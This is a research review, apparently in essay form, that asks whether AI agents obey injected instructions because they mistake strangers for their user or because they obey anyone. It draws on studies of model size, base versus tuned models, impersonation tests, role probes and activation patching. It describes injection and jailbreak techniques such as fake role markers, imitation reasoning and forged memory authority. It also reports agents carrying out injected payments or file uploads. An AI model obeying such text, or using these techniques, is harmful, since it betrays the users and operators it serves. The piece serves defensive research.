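Suppose a small and a large model both try to follow injected instructions half the time, but the small one succeeds in 30% of its tries and the large one in 90%. Attacks would then succeed 15% of the time against the small model and 45% against the large one, even though both try equally often.

A small model may fail to obey an injected instruction because it lacks the ability to follow it. Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) report what looks like an example in *Self-Study Reconsidered*. They studied systems in which a model writes questions about a document and then answers them, to make training material for another model. They planted a short rule in the middle of each passage. When the rule forbade summaries and the model was asked for one, Qwen3-1.7B obeyed the rule 26% of the time, Qwen3-4B 74% and Qwen3-32B 95%. Alimaskina and colleagues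 say the smallest model stuck to the request mainly because it couldn't carry out the competing instruction.

Their other tests support this reading. When the planted rule only required a certain phrase somewhere in the answer, every model complied more than 90% of the time, including the smallest. When the phrase had to be the whole answer, Qwen3-1.7B's compliance fell to 62%, because it tended to put the phrase first and then answer anyway. Averaged over all 17 planted rules, compliance was 70.5% at 1.7B, 94.2% at 4B and 92.4% at 32B, so most of the increase came by 4B, and the steep climb to 95% occurred in only one kind of conflict.

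Unlike the supplier's email, the planted rules also came under a highly privileged role tag, because the system that Alimaskina and colleagues studied puts the document in the system prompt. A larger model that had learned to respect the system role would have had a good reason to obey. The layout of the rule mattered too, at least for some models. Llama 3.1 8B obeyed a one-line version 55.8% of the time and a version written as a paragraph of policy 87.7% of the time, while Qwen3-32B obeyed nearly always in every layout. The values explanation predicts this consistency across layouts, but here we'd also expect it from a model that trusts its system prompt.

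In Chen and colleagues' tests of two other models without their defence, the success of attacks depended heavily on how difficult the attacker's task was. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks, Qwen3-4B completed 43.3% of its users' tasks, and 3.4% of attacks on it succeeded. Qwen3.6-27B completed 89.7% of users' tasks, and 26.7% of attacks succeeded. In a simpler test, the planted text only asked the model to begin its answer with a certain word, and an attack counted as successful if any of six versions worked. Attacks on both models succeeded in every case. The 4B model's low attack rate on AgentDojo is therefore poor evidence that it can tell its user's instructions from a stranger's.

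A rough correction is to divide each attack success rate by the share of user tasks the model completes, which assumes that the attackers' tasks are as hard as the users'. This gives about 8% for the small model and 30% for the large one. The ratio falls from almost eight to under four, so ability may explain much of the gap but probably not all of it. Edelman and colleagues' method is better because it gives the model the attacker's task as a direct user request, and so measures the model's ability on that task.

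Another option is to compare only models that can do the task. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) does this for Alibaba's older Qwen2.5 family, including only models that scored at least 90% without an attack. Attack success rose to 47.0% at 7B and then fell to 42.5% at 14B, though the 14B model ran in a compressed form. Llama 3.1 8B, which is almost the same size as the 7B Qwen model and about as accurate without an attack, had a rate of 27.1%. The 20-point gap between the two is far larger than the change from 7B to 14B.

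### Base models and tuned models

The second substitute is to compare a base model with its tuned version. The base model has had no helpfulness training, so the values explanation predicts that it will obey planted instructions less than the tuned model. The comparison goes against this prediction.

Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026), in *Hidden in the Comments*, tested ten models on 700 small, unfinished web applications, each with a comment describing an insecure way to complete it. Automatic detectors found security weaknesses of at least medium severity in 77.4% to 92.3% of completions, depending on the model. Size made no clear difference. A 13B model had one of the lowest rates, and a 3B model had the highest. The set included base versions of three of the tuned models, and each base model produced insecure code slightly more often than its tuned version.

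*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mostly studies where inside a network compliance arises, but it also compares one base model with its tuned version. The system message told the model to act as a company's customer service agent and stick to that subject, and the user's message tried to make it do something else. Given identical prompts, the base model complied with 65% of the attacks and the tuned model with 28%.

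| Model | Study | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Munir and colleagues | 87.7% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Munir and colleagues | 88.4% | 84.7% |
| Granite 4.0 3B | Munir and colleagues | 92.3% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | Wen and colleagues | 65% | 28% |

Neither study tests exactly what happens in the invoice case. Munir and colleagues' prompt asked the model to complete the parts of the code marked by comments, which gave the comments some authority. An assistant that knew exactly who its principal was could therefore have followed them, though a careful one would have objected to the insecure design. Base models were already near 90%, which left little room for tuning to raise the rate. The base and tuned models also received different layouts, because base models have no chat format.

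Wen and colleagues avoided the problem with layouts and left room for an increase, but they tested only one pair of models. Their attacks came from the user and conflicted with the system message, so they measured whether a model ranks the system message above the user. A model could do that reliably and still obey instructions in an email. The tuned model had also been through all of its developer's later training, which may have included practice at refusing such attacks. The fall from 65% to 28% reflects the combined effect of that training, and the helpfulness training alone could have raised the figure.

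### Whether a base model obeys at all

A base model learned to predict code in which a comment describing a function is usually followed by a function that fits the description. When a comment asks for insecure code, insecure code is therefore a good prediction. A tuned model might write the same code because it has learned to follow instructions. Similar rates of insecure code in the two models don't show that the cause is the same.

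The causes would be easier to tell apart if obeying were an unlikely continuation of the text. In ordinary text, a correctly formed call to a mail tool hardly ever follows an email asking for invoices. A base model should seldom comply there, so if its tuned version did, we could attribute much more of its compliance to tuning. Code comments are close to the opposite case, where obeying is a likely continuation. Wen and colleagues' prompts probably fall in between, since they resemble transcripts of an assistant answering a user, and in such transcripts the user often gets what they ask for.

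Munir and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is already present after pretraining, so instruction tuning isn't necessary for it. That seems right for planted comments, as long as "behaviour" means the output and not a motive. If the model was already acting on whatever text it saw, and tuning failed to teach it which text not to act on, the separation explanation describes the fault more naturally than the values explanation does. Someone who favours the values explanation could still reply that tuning later adds a real willingness to comply.

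Tuning also has several stages, which can have opposite effects. Two studies found mixed effects of tuning on related weaknesses, although neither tested injected instructions. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) measured how easily pressure in a prompt moves a model away from a true answer. The tuned model was more robust in 17 of 23 matched pairs, but the effect of tuning reversed with model size. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) measured how far cues in a prompt sway a model's answers at different points in its training. In 12 of 13 tests, susceptibility rose between the stage in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers and the final stage, reinforcement learning. The paper also reports that the same base model could end up more or less susceptible depending on the training recipe.

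If injection works in a similar way, a late training stage that rewards pleasing answers could make a model more obedient to strangers but still leave it safer than its base model. Comparing only the first and last versions would not reveal the increase.

### What changes from one released model to the next

Size, training data and safety training usually all change between one released model and the next. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks on agents, found that 26.3% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5, 12.6% against the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against the small GPT-5 Nano. The gap between GPT-5 and Nano is weak evidence for the values explanation, because Nano may have been unable to complete some of the attackers' tasks. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-5.4 more heavily against injection, which makes that model's improvement weak evidence against the explanation.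 The drop from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 could, for example, combine a rise of about 10 points from extra helpfulness training with a fall of about 24 points from extra safety training.

Chen and colleagues say they would ideally have trained models of different sizes with the same complete recipe and data, but they lacked the resources. That design would isolate the effect of size. To test the values explanation, researchers would need to start from one base model and vary the amount of helpfulness training, using examples in which the user's request is the only instruction. They could then give each version the same tasks as direct requests from the user, as requests that openly come from a stranger, and as requests from a stranger who imitates the user.

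If obedience to the open stranger rose along with the rest, that would favour the values explanation over the principal explanation. Su and colleagues came closest to this design when they retrained Qwen3-8B, because they changed only the training of a single model. But they trained it to ignore stray remarks rather than vary the amount of ordinary helpfulness training.

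## Experiments that change who appears to be speaking

Edelman and colleagues have run part of that comparison on six released models, with the user and the imitator but without the open stranger.

### The same task from the user and from an impostor

For each model, Edelman and colleagues drew more than a hundred random pairs of tasks from the part of AgentDojo that simulates office software. Each pair had one task for the user and one for the attacker. In the control condition, the assistant finished the user's task, and the user then asked for the attacker's task too. In the injection condition, the user asked only for the first task, and the attacker's task arrived inside a tool output, in text styled and laid out like a new message from the user.

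The control matters because models refuse some of AgentDojo's attack tasks no matter who asks. One such task is to send someone a security code found in the user's email and then delete the sent message.

| Model | Completed when the user asked | Completed when injected text posed as the user | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 66% |
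| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 104% |

Four of the six models were almost equally likely to comply whether the user or the impostor asked. The control also changes how the models rank. Claude Opus 5 has the second-lowest attack success rate but the highest ratio of compliance with impostors to compliance with users. That ratio is above 100%, but the excess is within the margin of error, and Edelman and colleagues doubt that the model prefers impostors to users. Nearly twice as many attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 as against Claude Opus 4.8, but the two models are about equal relative to how often each complies with its user.

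These figures come from tests that gave the attacker more freedom than AgentDojo's default setup. AgentDojo normally rewrites certain characters in tool outputs so that they can't be mistaken for layout, but Edelman and colleagues switched this off. The attacker still couldn't insert the special tokens that actually separate messages.

They then repeated the test on two models with the protection back on. With AgentDojo's usual format, GPT-5.4 completed 57.3% of the tasks for the user and 49.6% for the impostor, a ratio of 87%. The attack failed on Claude Opus 5 in that format but worked in another common one, which also protected line breaks and quotation marks, with a ratio of 84% (95% interval 76% to 92%). So the permissive assumption raises the figures somewhat but doesn't create the effect. The dependence on format is also some evidence against the values explanation, because a stranger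 has no more authority in one format than in another, and a model that knowingly obeyed strangers would have little reason to behave differently in the two.

AgentDojo is also weak for this purpose because its attack tasks often look like attacks. Edelman and colleagues therefore built a second test in which any task could be the user's or the attacker's. It has 24 tasks involving bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and heating controls. In each one, the model reads a tool output and acts on what it finds. For example, it might have to add a meeting to the calendar if an email names a time and place, and otherwise save a note. No two tasks lead to the same action and doing nothing is never correct, so a program can always determine whose task the model carried out.

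Without an injection, every model took the right action more than 95% of the time. With one, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 did the impostor's task every time, Claude Sonnet 5 did it 98.8% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 98.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 72.5%. About a third of the possible pairings involve a sensitive request, such as paying an invoice total into an outside account, so innocuous requests alone can't explain the rates near 100%.

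A model's susceptibility to injected instructions evidently varies from one test to another. Claude Opus 4.8 resisted better in AgentDojo than in the second test, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did the reverse. The Claude result may be because a suspicious request leads the model to treat the message containing it as less credible, but neither test was designed to check this.

### What a success rate leaves open

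It is tempting to read the ratio as the share of cases in which the disguise worked. That is only right if the model never obeys a stranger it has recognised. Let *q* be the chance that the model takes the injected text for the user's, *u* its rate of compliance with the user, and *t* its rate of compliance with text that it knows to be a stranger's. Attack success is then

*s* = *qu* + (1 − *q*)*t*, which gives *q* = (*s* − *t*) / (*u* − *t*).

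For Claude Opus 4.8, *u* is 0.348 and *s* is 0.220. Nobody measured *t* in this experiment, so we can only try out values:

| If the model obeys a recognised stranger | then the disguise works |
|---|---|
| never (*t* = 0) | 63% of the time |
| 10% of the time | 48% of the time |
| 22% of the time | never |

The top row represents the principal explanation, since every successful attack comes from a mistake about the speaker. The bottom row represents the values explanation, in which the model always recognizes who is really speaking but sometimes obeys anyway. Both rows, and every case between them, give an attack success rate of 22.0%. These cases illustrate what the data allow and are not estimates of what happens inside Claude Opus 4.8.

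When the ratio is near 100%, success rates alone also can't show whether the model is nearly always deceived or obeys everyone equally. If Claude Opus 5 obeys recognised strangers less often than it obeys its user, the formula puts *q* at about 1, which means the disguise nearly always works. But if it obeys everyone equally, *t* equals *u* and any value of *q* fits.

We lack a measurement of how often the model does the same tasks for someone who is openly a stranger. The nearest available figure is for Claude Sonnet 5, which acted on plainly injected text in none of 40 runs in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7% at 95% confidence. Putting 0 and 7% into the formula gives a *q* between 0.62 and 0.66 for Sonnet 5, and over 90% of the successful attacks on it would then come from mistaken identity. This estimate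 is rough because the test was small, used other tasks, and gave the agent written rules, but it suggests that the disguise accounted for most of the successful attacks on this model.

The formula also treats belief as all or nothing, though a half-convinced model might add a calendar entry but not make a payment. And because it uses averages over tasks, it overestimates *q* if the disguise works best on the tasks that the model does most readily for its user.

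### Asking the model who spoke

A more direct approach is to ask the model where a message came from. In a test they call "who said what", Edelman and colleagues showed a model a conversation, quoted a few words from it, and asked whether the message containing those words was a tool result. They compared the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no". The model has nothing to obey or refuse in this test, so a wrong answer can't come from a tendency to obey strangers.

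They varied two kinds of cue separately:

- *Content.* They took ordinary conversations between users, assistants and tools and put the contents of several consecutive messages into one message, with nothing to mark the joins. A user's words might then sit inside a tool output.
- *Structure.* They filled every message with random text from the web, so that style gave no clue to the speaker, and added imitation markers suggesting that a new message had begun.

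Misplaced content rarely misled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but fake structure did. GPT-5.4 was misled more often by misplaced content than by fake structure. Edelman and colleagues conclude that models use different mixtures of content and structure as cues and rarely rely on the true separators. This broadens the account by Ye and colleagues, who had traced role confusion to style. It also helps explain why the attacks in AgentDojo, which used both cues at once, worked so well.

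Tests on ordinary conversations can miss such reliance entirely. Qwen3.5-27B identified the source of the content correctly in every ordinary conversation, but never when the content was misplaced or the markers imitated its own chat format. Training it to resist one kind of cue did little or nothing to help it resist the other.

The evidence that models make these errors is stronger than the evidence for how the models compare. For fake structure, Edelman and colleagues tried several imitations on each model and reported the most effective, so those results are closer to a worst case than a typical one. The scores also shifted with the exact wording of the question, and the researchers don't claim that any model uses the same mixture everywhere.

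Edelman and colleagues tested whether models that obey injections also mistake their source. They quoted parts of tool outputs to Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B and asked whether each part came from the user or a tool. Both models misattributed part of a tool output in all 1,000 conversations with an injection and in none of 1,000 without one. Across their settings, the parts a model misattributed were exactly those from injections it had acted on. This is the best behavioural evidence for the principal explanation, because models that knew a stranger was speaking and obeyed anyway should have been able to say so.

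The match broke down when the injected text also told the model how to answer questions about sources. Gemma then misattributed almost none of the injections and Qwen only a quarter, because the models were following an instruction planted in a tool output. When an attacker can influence the answers in this way, a correct one is weak evidence of whether the model has worked out who is speaking. Edelman and colleagues then read the models' internal activations, a method that the same trick did not defeat.

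### Position, role and label

Cues to the source of an instruction also affect what models do when nobody is impersonating anyone. An instruction in a system message usually comes earlier than one in an email, has a different role tag and names its source in different words. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, varied these three cues separately. They tested 14 open-weight models, most with written reasoning both on and off, and scored about 1.9 million replies.

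These experiments use harmless instructions that conflict with each other. For instance, five sources might each ask for a different style of capitalisation in the same file. The wording of each instruction stays the same while its place in the conversation changes, and a program checks which instruction the reply followed. Most of the reported percentages exclude replies that followed none of the instructions.

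The position of the instructions had a large effect. When a user's instruction and a note from the assistant's saved memory shared one message, models followed the one listed first between 72% and 95% of the time, depending on the model. When the two were in separate messages, models followed the same first instruction between 23% and 63% of the time, although its authority had not changed. Alibaba's Qwen 3 models usually followed the later message. They may be applying a reasonable habit too widely, because in ordinary conversation a later message often corrects an earlier one. Consistent with this, the later instruction's advantage on Qwen 3 shrank by 17 to 29 percentage points when both instructions came before the task, so that neither looked like a correction to it.

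The system message gave surprisingly little protection. Qwen 3 followed a policy placed first in that message in only 6% to 17% of its conflicts with later instructions, and Qwen 3.5 did so in 12% to 42%. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which received the policy in the developer message, followed it in 63% and 76% of conflicts. This is likely because OpenAI trained them to follow its ranking of roles, although the Qwen and gpt-oss models differ in other ways too. The gpt-oss models also often asked a question instead of acting. When Laddha and colleagues counted all usable replies, the smaller gpt-oss model followed the policy 35% of the time and the larger one 51%.

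One experiment separated the effect of the role tag from that of the wording. It placed a policy either in the real system or developer message or in a user message, with the same line of text calling it the operator's policy or the repository's configuration. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, models followed the policy less often when it was in the system or developer message than when it was in the user message. The gap ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points and appeared in every model, with or without reasoning.

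This result doesn't establish that a written claim to speak for the operator counts for more than actually being the operator, because the two versions also differed in where the policy stood relative to the tool descriptions. The chat formats put those descriptions in the same turn as the real policy. In formatting tasks, which have no tools, the real role had no clear disadvantage in any model. On gpt-oss it helped in those tasks, and it helped most when the policy came last, winning about 88% of the time, against 54% to 63% for the labelled text. A role tag can therefore have an effect that no wording reproduces, at least in models trained to respect it.

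Another of their experiments addresses whether models are unwilling to apply a ranking or unable to work it out. They wrote a priority number beside each of two conflicting instructions and told the model that the lower number wins. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B followed the rule in 95% of the replies that chose an instruction. The same model gave priority to a policy placed first in the system message only 37% of the time. Unwillingness to rank instructions does not easily explain this difference. The model seems able to respect a rank that is spelled out but poor at inferring one from roles, which favours the part of the principal explanation that concerns authority. The evidence is not conclusive, because the numbering rule was itself an instruction that the model obeyed. Also, no model kept even two numbered levels in order in 95% of all usable replies.

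### Social standing

People usually signal authority with words like "the director wants this by Friday", and models learn from a lot of such text. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares these signals with formal roles. The six models it tests, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and each task is a single request with conflicting format rules, such as writing in English or in French.

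When given a single rule, the models followed it 75% to 91% of the time. When the system message gave one rule and the user gave another, they followed only the system's rule in 10% to 46% of replies on average. Geng and colleagues then put both rules in one user message and attributed them to people or sources of different standing. The table shows, among replies that followed exactly one rule, the share that followed the rule from the higher-ranked source.

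| Model | System over user | Chief executive over intern | Scientific journal over personal blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Every social cue scored higher than the system role. Geng and colleagues infer that models absorb social hierarchies in pretraining and that these hierarchies influence the models more than the roles developers add later.

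The results of the social and system-role tests are less directly comparable than they look in the table. In the social tests, each rule was attributed to the higher-ranked source as often as to the lower, so a model that ignored rank would score about 50%. Against that baseline, GPT-4o mini clearly deferred to rank, the chief executive's rank had little effect on Qwen 7B, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the intern more often than not. The majority was the only higher-ranked source that all three models followed more often than not. In the system-role tests, the system's rule always came first and the user's rule came with the task, so the low scores may partly reflect the preference for later messages that Laddha and colleagues found in some models.

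Even so, a few words about authority can change what some models do when no formal role has changed. In the invoice case, the supplier might write that the user's finance director has approved the request. A model swayed by this might treat the text as coming from the director, or it might identify the supplier as the author and still give weight to the supposed approval. Either would be a mistake about the principal. A model that obeyed everyone would act the same with or without the director's name.

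Geng and colleagues also measured which rule models followed when they mentioned the conflict. GPT-4o mentioned it in 12% of replies, and in those it almost never followed the user's rule alone. Llama 70B mentioned it in 20% of replies, and in those it followed the user's rule 38% of the time and the system's 31%. Noticing the conflict evidently didn't lead Llama to respect the ranking. This looks more like indifference to rank than confusion about the speaker, though Llama may never have learned that the system message is supposed to take priority.

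### Text that makes no claim to authority

Several experiments found that models sometimes obey text that is openly from a low-ranked source, which disguise can't explain. When the user and a tool result gave conflicting instructions, Laddha and colleagues found that models followed the user 53% to 79% of the time, depending on the model. Models therefore followed the tool result in at least a fifth of these conflicts, although under the instruction hierarchy they never should. The researchers also tested each instruction alone. Models followed it more often when it came from the user than when it came from the tool, but the difference ranged from 25 percentage points down to almost nothing.

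A model that shows almost no difference seems to ignore rank. However, the tool in this benchmark reads a configuration file, and people often want an assistant to follow their configuration, so following it may be good judgement when the user has said nothing to the contrary. That reasoning doesn't apply when the user has just asked for something else.

*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) kept a statement fixed and changed only a marker saying whether its source was trusted. The statement might say that a customer's order should be cancelled when the right action was an exchange. Across five open models, changing the marker changed the action in 5.4% of cases where the statement pointed to a wrong action and in 1.7% where it supported the right one. The error rate was 6.7% with no added statement, 9.5% with a misleading statement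 marked as untrusted, and 12.2% with the same statement marked as trusted. So the models respond to the marker, but they discount untrusted text only in part.

The marker stated the source's standing outright, so misidentifying the source is a poor explanation of the rise from 6.7% to 9.5%. Obedience could explain it, but so could gullibility, because many of these statements can work as evidence and a model may have believed them.

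Liao and colleagues also removed the written policy specifying which sources could determine an action. Like the information test, this changes the information the model has about authority without changing its training. For Mistral Small, the rate of errors caused by untrusted statements was 20.8% without the policy and 2.7% with it, so the model mostly lacked the rule. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the policy made no clear difference: the rate was 27.2% without it and 28.1% with it. That could mean the model gives no weight to a source's rank, but DeepSeek also got 20.5% of the tasks wrong when there was no misleading statement, so a general lack of ability is at least as likely.

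The clearest case of models obeying undisguised injected instructions comes from experiments on agents with a saved memory. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) addresses the risk that a forged claim of authority in that memory could make an agent override a legitimate record, such as one telling it to preserve the user's files. As a control, it used a casual request that gave a reason but claimed no authority. All ten tested model services carried out this request when not instructed to reflect first. Much of the forged claims' apparent success therefore came from the models' readiness to act on whatever the memory contained.

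In these experiments, the formula's *t* was well above zero, and without the control, the attack success rate would have overstated the disguise's effect. It is less clear whether this shows bad values, because an agent's memory normally holds what its user has told it, and a model could reasonably assume that the user endorses anything stored there. Researchers could test this by telling the agent that an outsider wrote the record and seeing whether it still carries out the request.

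## Measurements inside the network

A model's behaviour can't always show whether it mistook a stranger for its user or recognised the stranger and obeyed anyway. Several research groups have therefore examined the numbers a network computes between reading a text and writing a reply. Their results seem to conflict. Ye and colleagues conclude that models misperceive where injected text comes from, while Wen and colleagues find signs of an attack in a network's first layers even when the model goes on to comply.

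### Probes, steering and patching

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and the next layer computes new hidden states from these. Qwen3-4B, for example, has 36 layers and uses 2,560 numbers in each hidden state. A model chooses its next token using the hidden state from the last layer.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts something about the text from a hidden state. If **h** is the hidden state, the probe gives each possible role *r* the probability

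*P*(*r* | **h**) = exp(**w**<sub>r</sub> · **h** + *b*<sub>r</sub>) / Σ<sub>s</sub> exp(**w**<sub>s</sub> · **h** + *b*<sub>s</sub>),

where the sum runs over all the roles. Researchers fit the weights **w** and *b* to labelled examples and then check the probe on new ones. In the invoice case, a probe could estimate how far the network represents the supplier's request as the user's words. An accurate probe shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but the model may not use it. The probe may also have learned something else that usually goes with the label.

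To find out what the model uses, researchers have to change the hidden states and see whether the reply changes. In steering, they add a fixed direction **v** to the hidden state,

**h**′ = **h** + *α***v**,

where *α* sets the strength of the push. In activation patching, they run the model on one text, save a hidden state, and put it in place of the corresponding hidden state while the model processes another text. If a model that was about to obey now refuses, the replaced state carried something that mattered. The share of cases in which this happens is the flip rate.

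Both methods need controls, because a large enough change in any direction can disrupt a reply. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which uses patching to study how models read code, warns that the results depend on which prompts researchers contrast and how they measure the change.

### Text that sounds like a user

Ye and colleagues wanted a probe that responds only to role tags. Tag and style usually agree in ordinary conversations, so a probe trained on them could learn style instead. They therefore put each of 250 passages of ordinary web text under all five role tags, including the one for the model's own reasoning, so that neither wording nor topic would indicate the role. They also added filler so that position wouldn't indicate it. They accepted a probe only if it also identified roles correctly in real conversations, which were not in its training data.

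They then took 200 real conversations and put everything in them under a tool tag. The probes still mostly classified the users' messages as user text, though they should have classified them as tool output if tags determined how the network represents text.

| Model | "User" score under a user tag | "User" score under a tool tag | "Tool" score under a tool tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
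| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Changing the tag affected the models' own answers even less. Under a tool tag, they still scored 85% to 98% as assistant text. In a conversation about gardening, gpt-oss-20b's written reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the right tags, 83% with no tags and 85% under a user tag. Ye and colleagues infer that tags and style feed the same internal feature, and that style has the larger effect when the two conflict.

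Position was the cue that mattered for the system role. On gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the start of the input scored close to 100% as system text, and the score fell steadily for text placed later. A genuine system message placed 100 tokens in scored only 5%. This result comes from one model, but it may explain why system messages protected some models so poorly in the experiments on conflicting instructions.

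The table probably overstates the confusion in an ordinary attack. Ye and colleagues put whole conversations under the tool tag, so each user message sat among replies that made it look like part of a chat. A request planted in an email lacks those surrounding replies. In their measurements of 100 attacks on an agent, commands hidden in web pages averaged 51% as user text and 32.5% as tool output.

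The meaning of a high "user" score is also uncertain. A user tag marks who is speaking, but it also marks the text as needing a response. The probe learned whatever the tag does to a hidden state, so the score could reflect either of these or both. If it mainly tracks whether text needs a response, a high score for an injected command fits the separation explanation as well as the principal explanation. The model would be treating the command as something to act on without attributing it to anyone.

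### From misreading to obedience

Ye and colleagues tested whether these scores matter by using an attack that adds imitation reasoning, written in the model's own style, to text from an untrusted source. They tried it on six OpenAI models with 313 harmful requests that the models almost always refused without the attack. When another model rewrote the imitation reasoning in ordinary prose, keeping the argument but removing the style, the attack's average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

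Absurd reasons for complying worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%). A model evaluating the text as a stranger's argument should comply less often when the reasons are absurd, but one that treats the text as its own earlier conclusion might not re-evaluate it. The probe scores on gpt-oss-20b fit the second explanation. The imitation scored 79% as reasoning, the model's genuine reasoning 68%, and the rewritten version 29%.

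In that experiment the attack came in the user's own message and asked for things the model should refuse anyone, so it was a jailbreak. Removing the style also shows that style matters, but not that it works by changing the perceived source. A familiar style might just make the conclusion easier for the model to continue. Ye and colleagues also ran a version closer to the invoice case, in which a web page carried a command to upload a secret file. An ordinary planted command succeeded in 0% to 2% of attempts on five of the models and 26% on gpt-oss-20b. Adding imitation reasoning raised the rates to between 56% and 70%.

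Their other agent experiment, which left out the imitation reasoning, is the most relevant to the supplier's email. They kept one command fixed and varied only the text around it, using 212 versions that differed in formatting and in the role attributed to the command. They ran 1,000 trials on gpt-oss-20b and used the probe to measure how strongly the command itself registered as user text. Attacks succeeded in 2% of trials in the lowest-scoring group and 70% in the highest-scoring group.

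Perhaps versions that claimed to come from the user were just better attacks for some other reason. Ye and colleagues checked this with a regression that included the claimed role:

log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01*U* + 0.84 (if the text claimed to be the user's) − 0.64 (if it claimed to be a tool's),

where *U* is the "user" score between 0 and 1. With the claimed role held fixed, a rise of ten percentage points in *U* multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. The standard error on the coefficient is 1.30, so the multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.4.

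The 2% figure also helps fill a gap in the impersonation experiments, which did not measure how often a model obeys a command it has recognised as a stranger's. If a low score means that gpt-oss-20b recognised the command as foreign, then it hardly ever obeyed such commands, which is hard to reconcile with the values explanation. However, some of the lowest-scoring versions formatted the command as a record of a tool's activity, which may have made it look less like a command.

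Ye and colleagues varied the text but did not directly change the hidden states. The text affected both the score and the model's behaviour, so the score could be a very good indicator of a successful attack without being a step in how the attack works. To show that it is a step, researchers would need to steer or patch the source information directly while keeping the text the same.

### A role probe that detects impersonation

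Edelman and colleagues turned role probes into a practical detector. The application always knows each message's true role, so it can raise an alarm if the probes indicate that the model internally represents part of a tool output as something else. The researchers trained the probes on conversations with genuine separators and role tags but random tokens for messages, so the probes could not learn from style or meaning. Their probes used every layer at once and were given whole conversations, whereas those of Ye and colleagues were given single messages.

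On Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, the probes caught more than 99% of the impersonations in the test without flagging any harmless tool output. They outperformed classifiers trained on actual injections and the best of more than a hundred probes built for each model using Ye and colleagues' method. They also caught the injections that had made direct questioning unreliable by telling the model how to answer questions about sources.

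When Edelman and colleagues asked the models directly who had sent the text, without interference from the injected text, the models answered wrongly about the same tool outputs that the probe flagged as compromised. This overlap makes it more likely that role probes track something close to attribution. A probe that only measured whether text needed a response would be less likely to match the models' answers about who sent it.

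Edelman and colleagues left out injections that never fooled the model in eight runs, so the near-perfect score doesn't show that misattribution separates successful attacks from failed ones. Leaving them out makes sense for a detector, because an attack that always fails does little harm. But to explain obedience, we would also want the probe's scores for the excluded injections. If they registered as user text just as strongly, something other than attribution must have stopped the model from obeying.

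The detector also can't catch an injection that doesn't impersonate anyone. If the supplier openly asked for the invoices and the assistant sent them, the email would register as tool output throughout and the alarm would not go off. Researchers could make use of this gap, even though it is a weakness for developers. Obeyed injections that set off no alarm would be candidates for the values explanation, and their share of all obeyed injections would show how much of the problem lies outside impersonation.

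### Attacks that show up early and decisions that come late

Wen and colleagues tested five tuned models of 4 to 32 billion parameters in the same customer service set-up as their base-model comparison. Some user messages were attacks and others were ordinary questions. In Qwen3-4B, the main model they studied, a probe distinguished the two with at least 80% accuracy at every layer, including the first.

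They then looked for the layers that controlled the response. For each successful attack, they replaced the hidden state of the prompt's last token with the average state from runs in which the model had resisted. This patching had little effect up to layer 18, began to work at layer 19, and reversed about nine in ten cases at layer 24. In the other models, too, it worked only in later layers. In the main tests, patching the best layers reversed 77% to 92% of cases.

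The best control used prompts that succeeded on some runs and failed on others, so the attack text was identical in both cases. Patching in the average state from resistant runs at layer 24 raised the chance of resisting from 57% to 93%. Patching in the average from obedient runs left it nearly unchanged at 54%, and random noise of the same size lowered it to 15%. The effect therefore depends on what the inserted state contains.

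Wen and colleagues found that most of the relevant signal at layer 24 had built up in earlier layers. Replacing the full state at that layer reversed 90.5% of cases, but replacing only the output of either of the layer's two components reversed just 21%. The signal is also compact, since changing the state along only eight directions reversed 81% of cases.

They describe the model as recognising an attack early and acting late, but the early recognition is shallow, which weakens the result as support for the values explanation. When they altered the spelling of the attacks, a first-layer detector caught only 13.3% of them, while one at layer 24 caught them all. The first layer evidently registers the words that attacks tend to use. The same early signal was present in the base version of Qwen3-4B, which had never been trained in whose instructions to follow.

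The late effect is also weaker evidence about motives than it seems. The inserted state comes from a model that is about to refuse, so it carries the outcome of whatever led to the refusal, which could be better recognition of the source, a firmer grasp of rank or greater reluctance to comply. Patching shows where in the network the outcome can be changed, but not which of these produced it.

### The results for indirect injection

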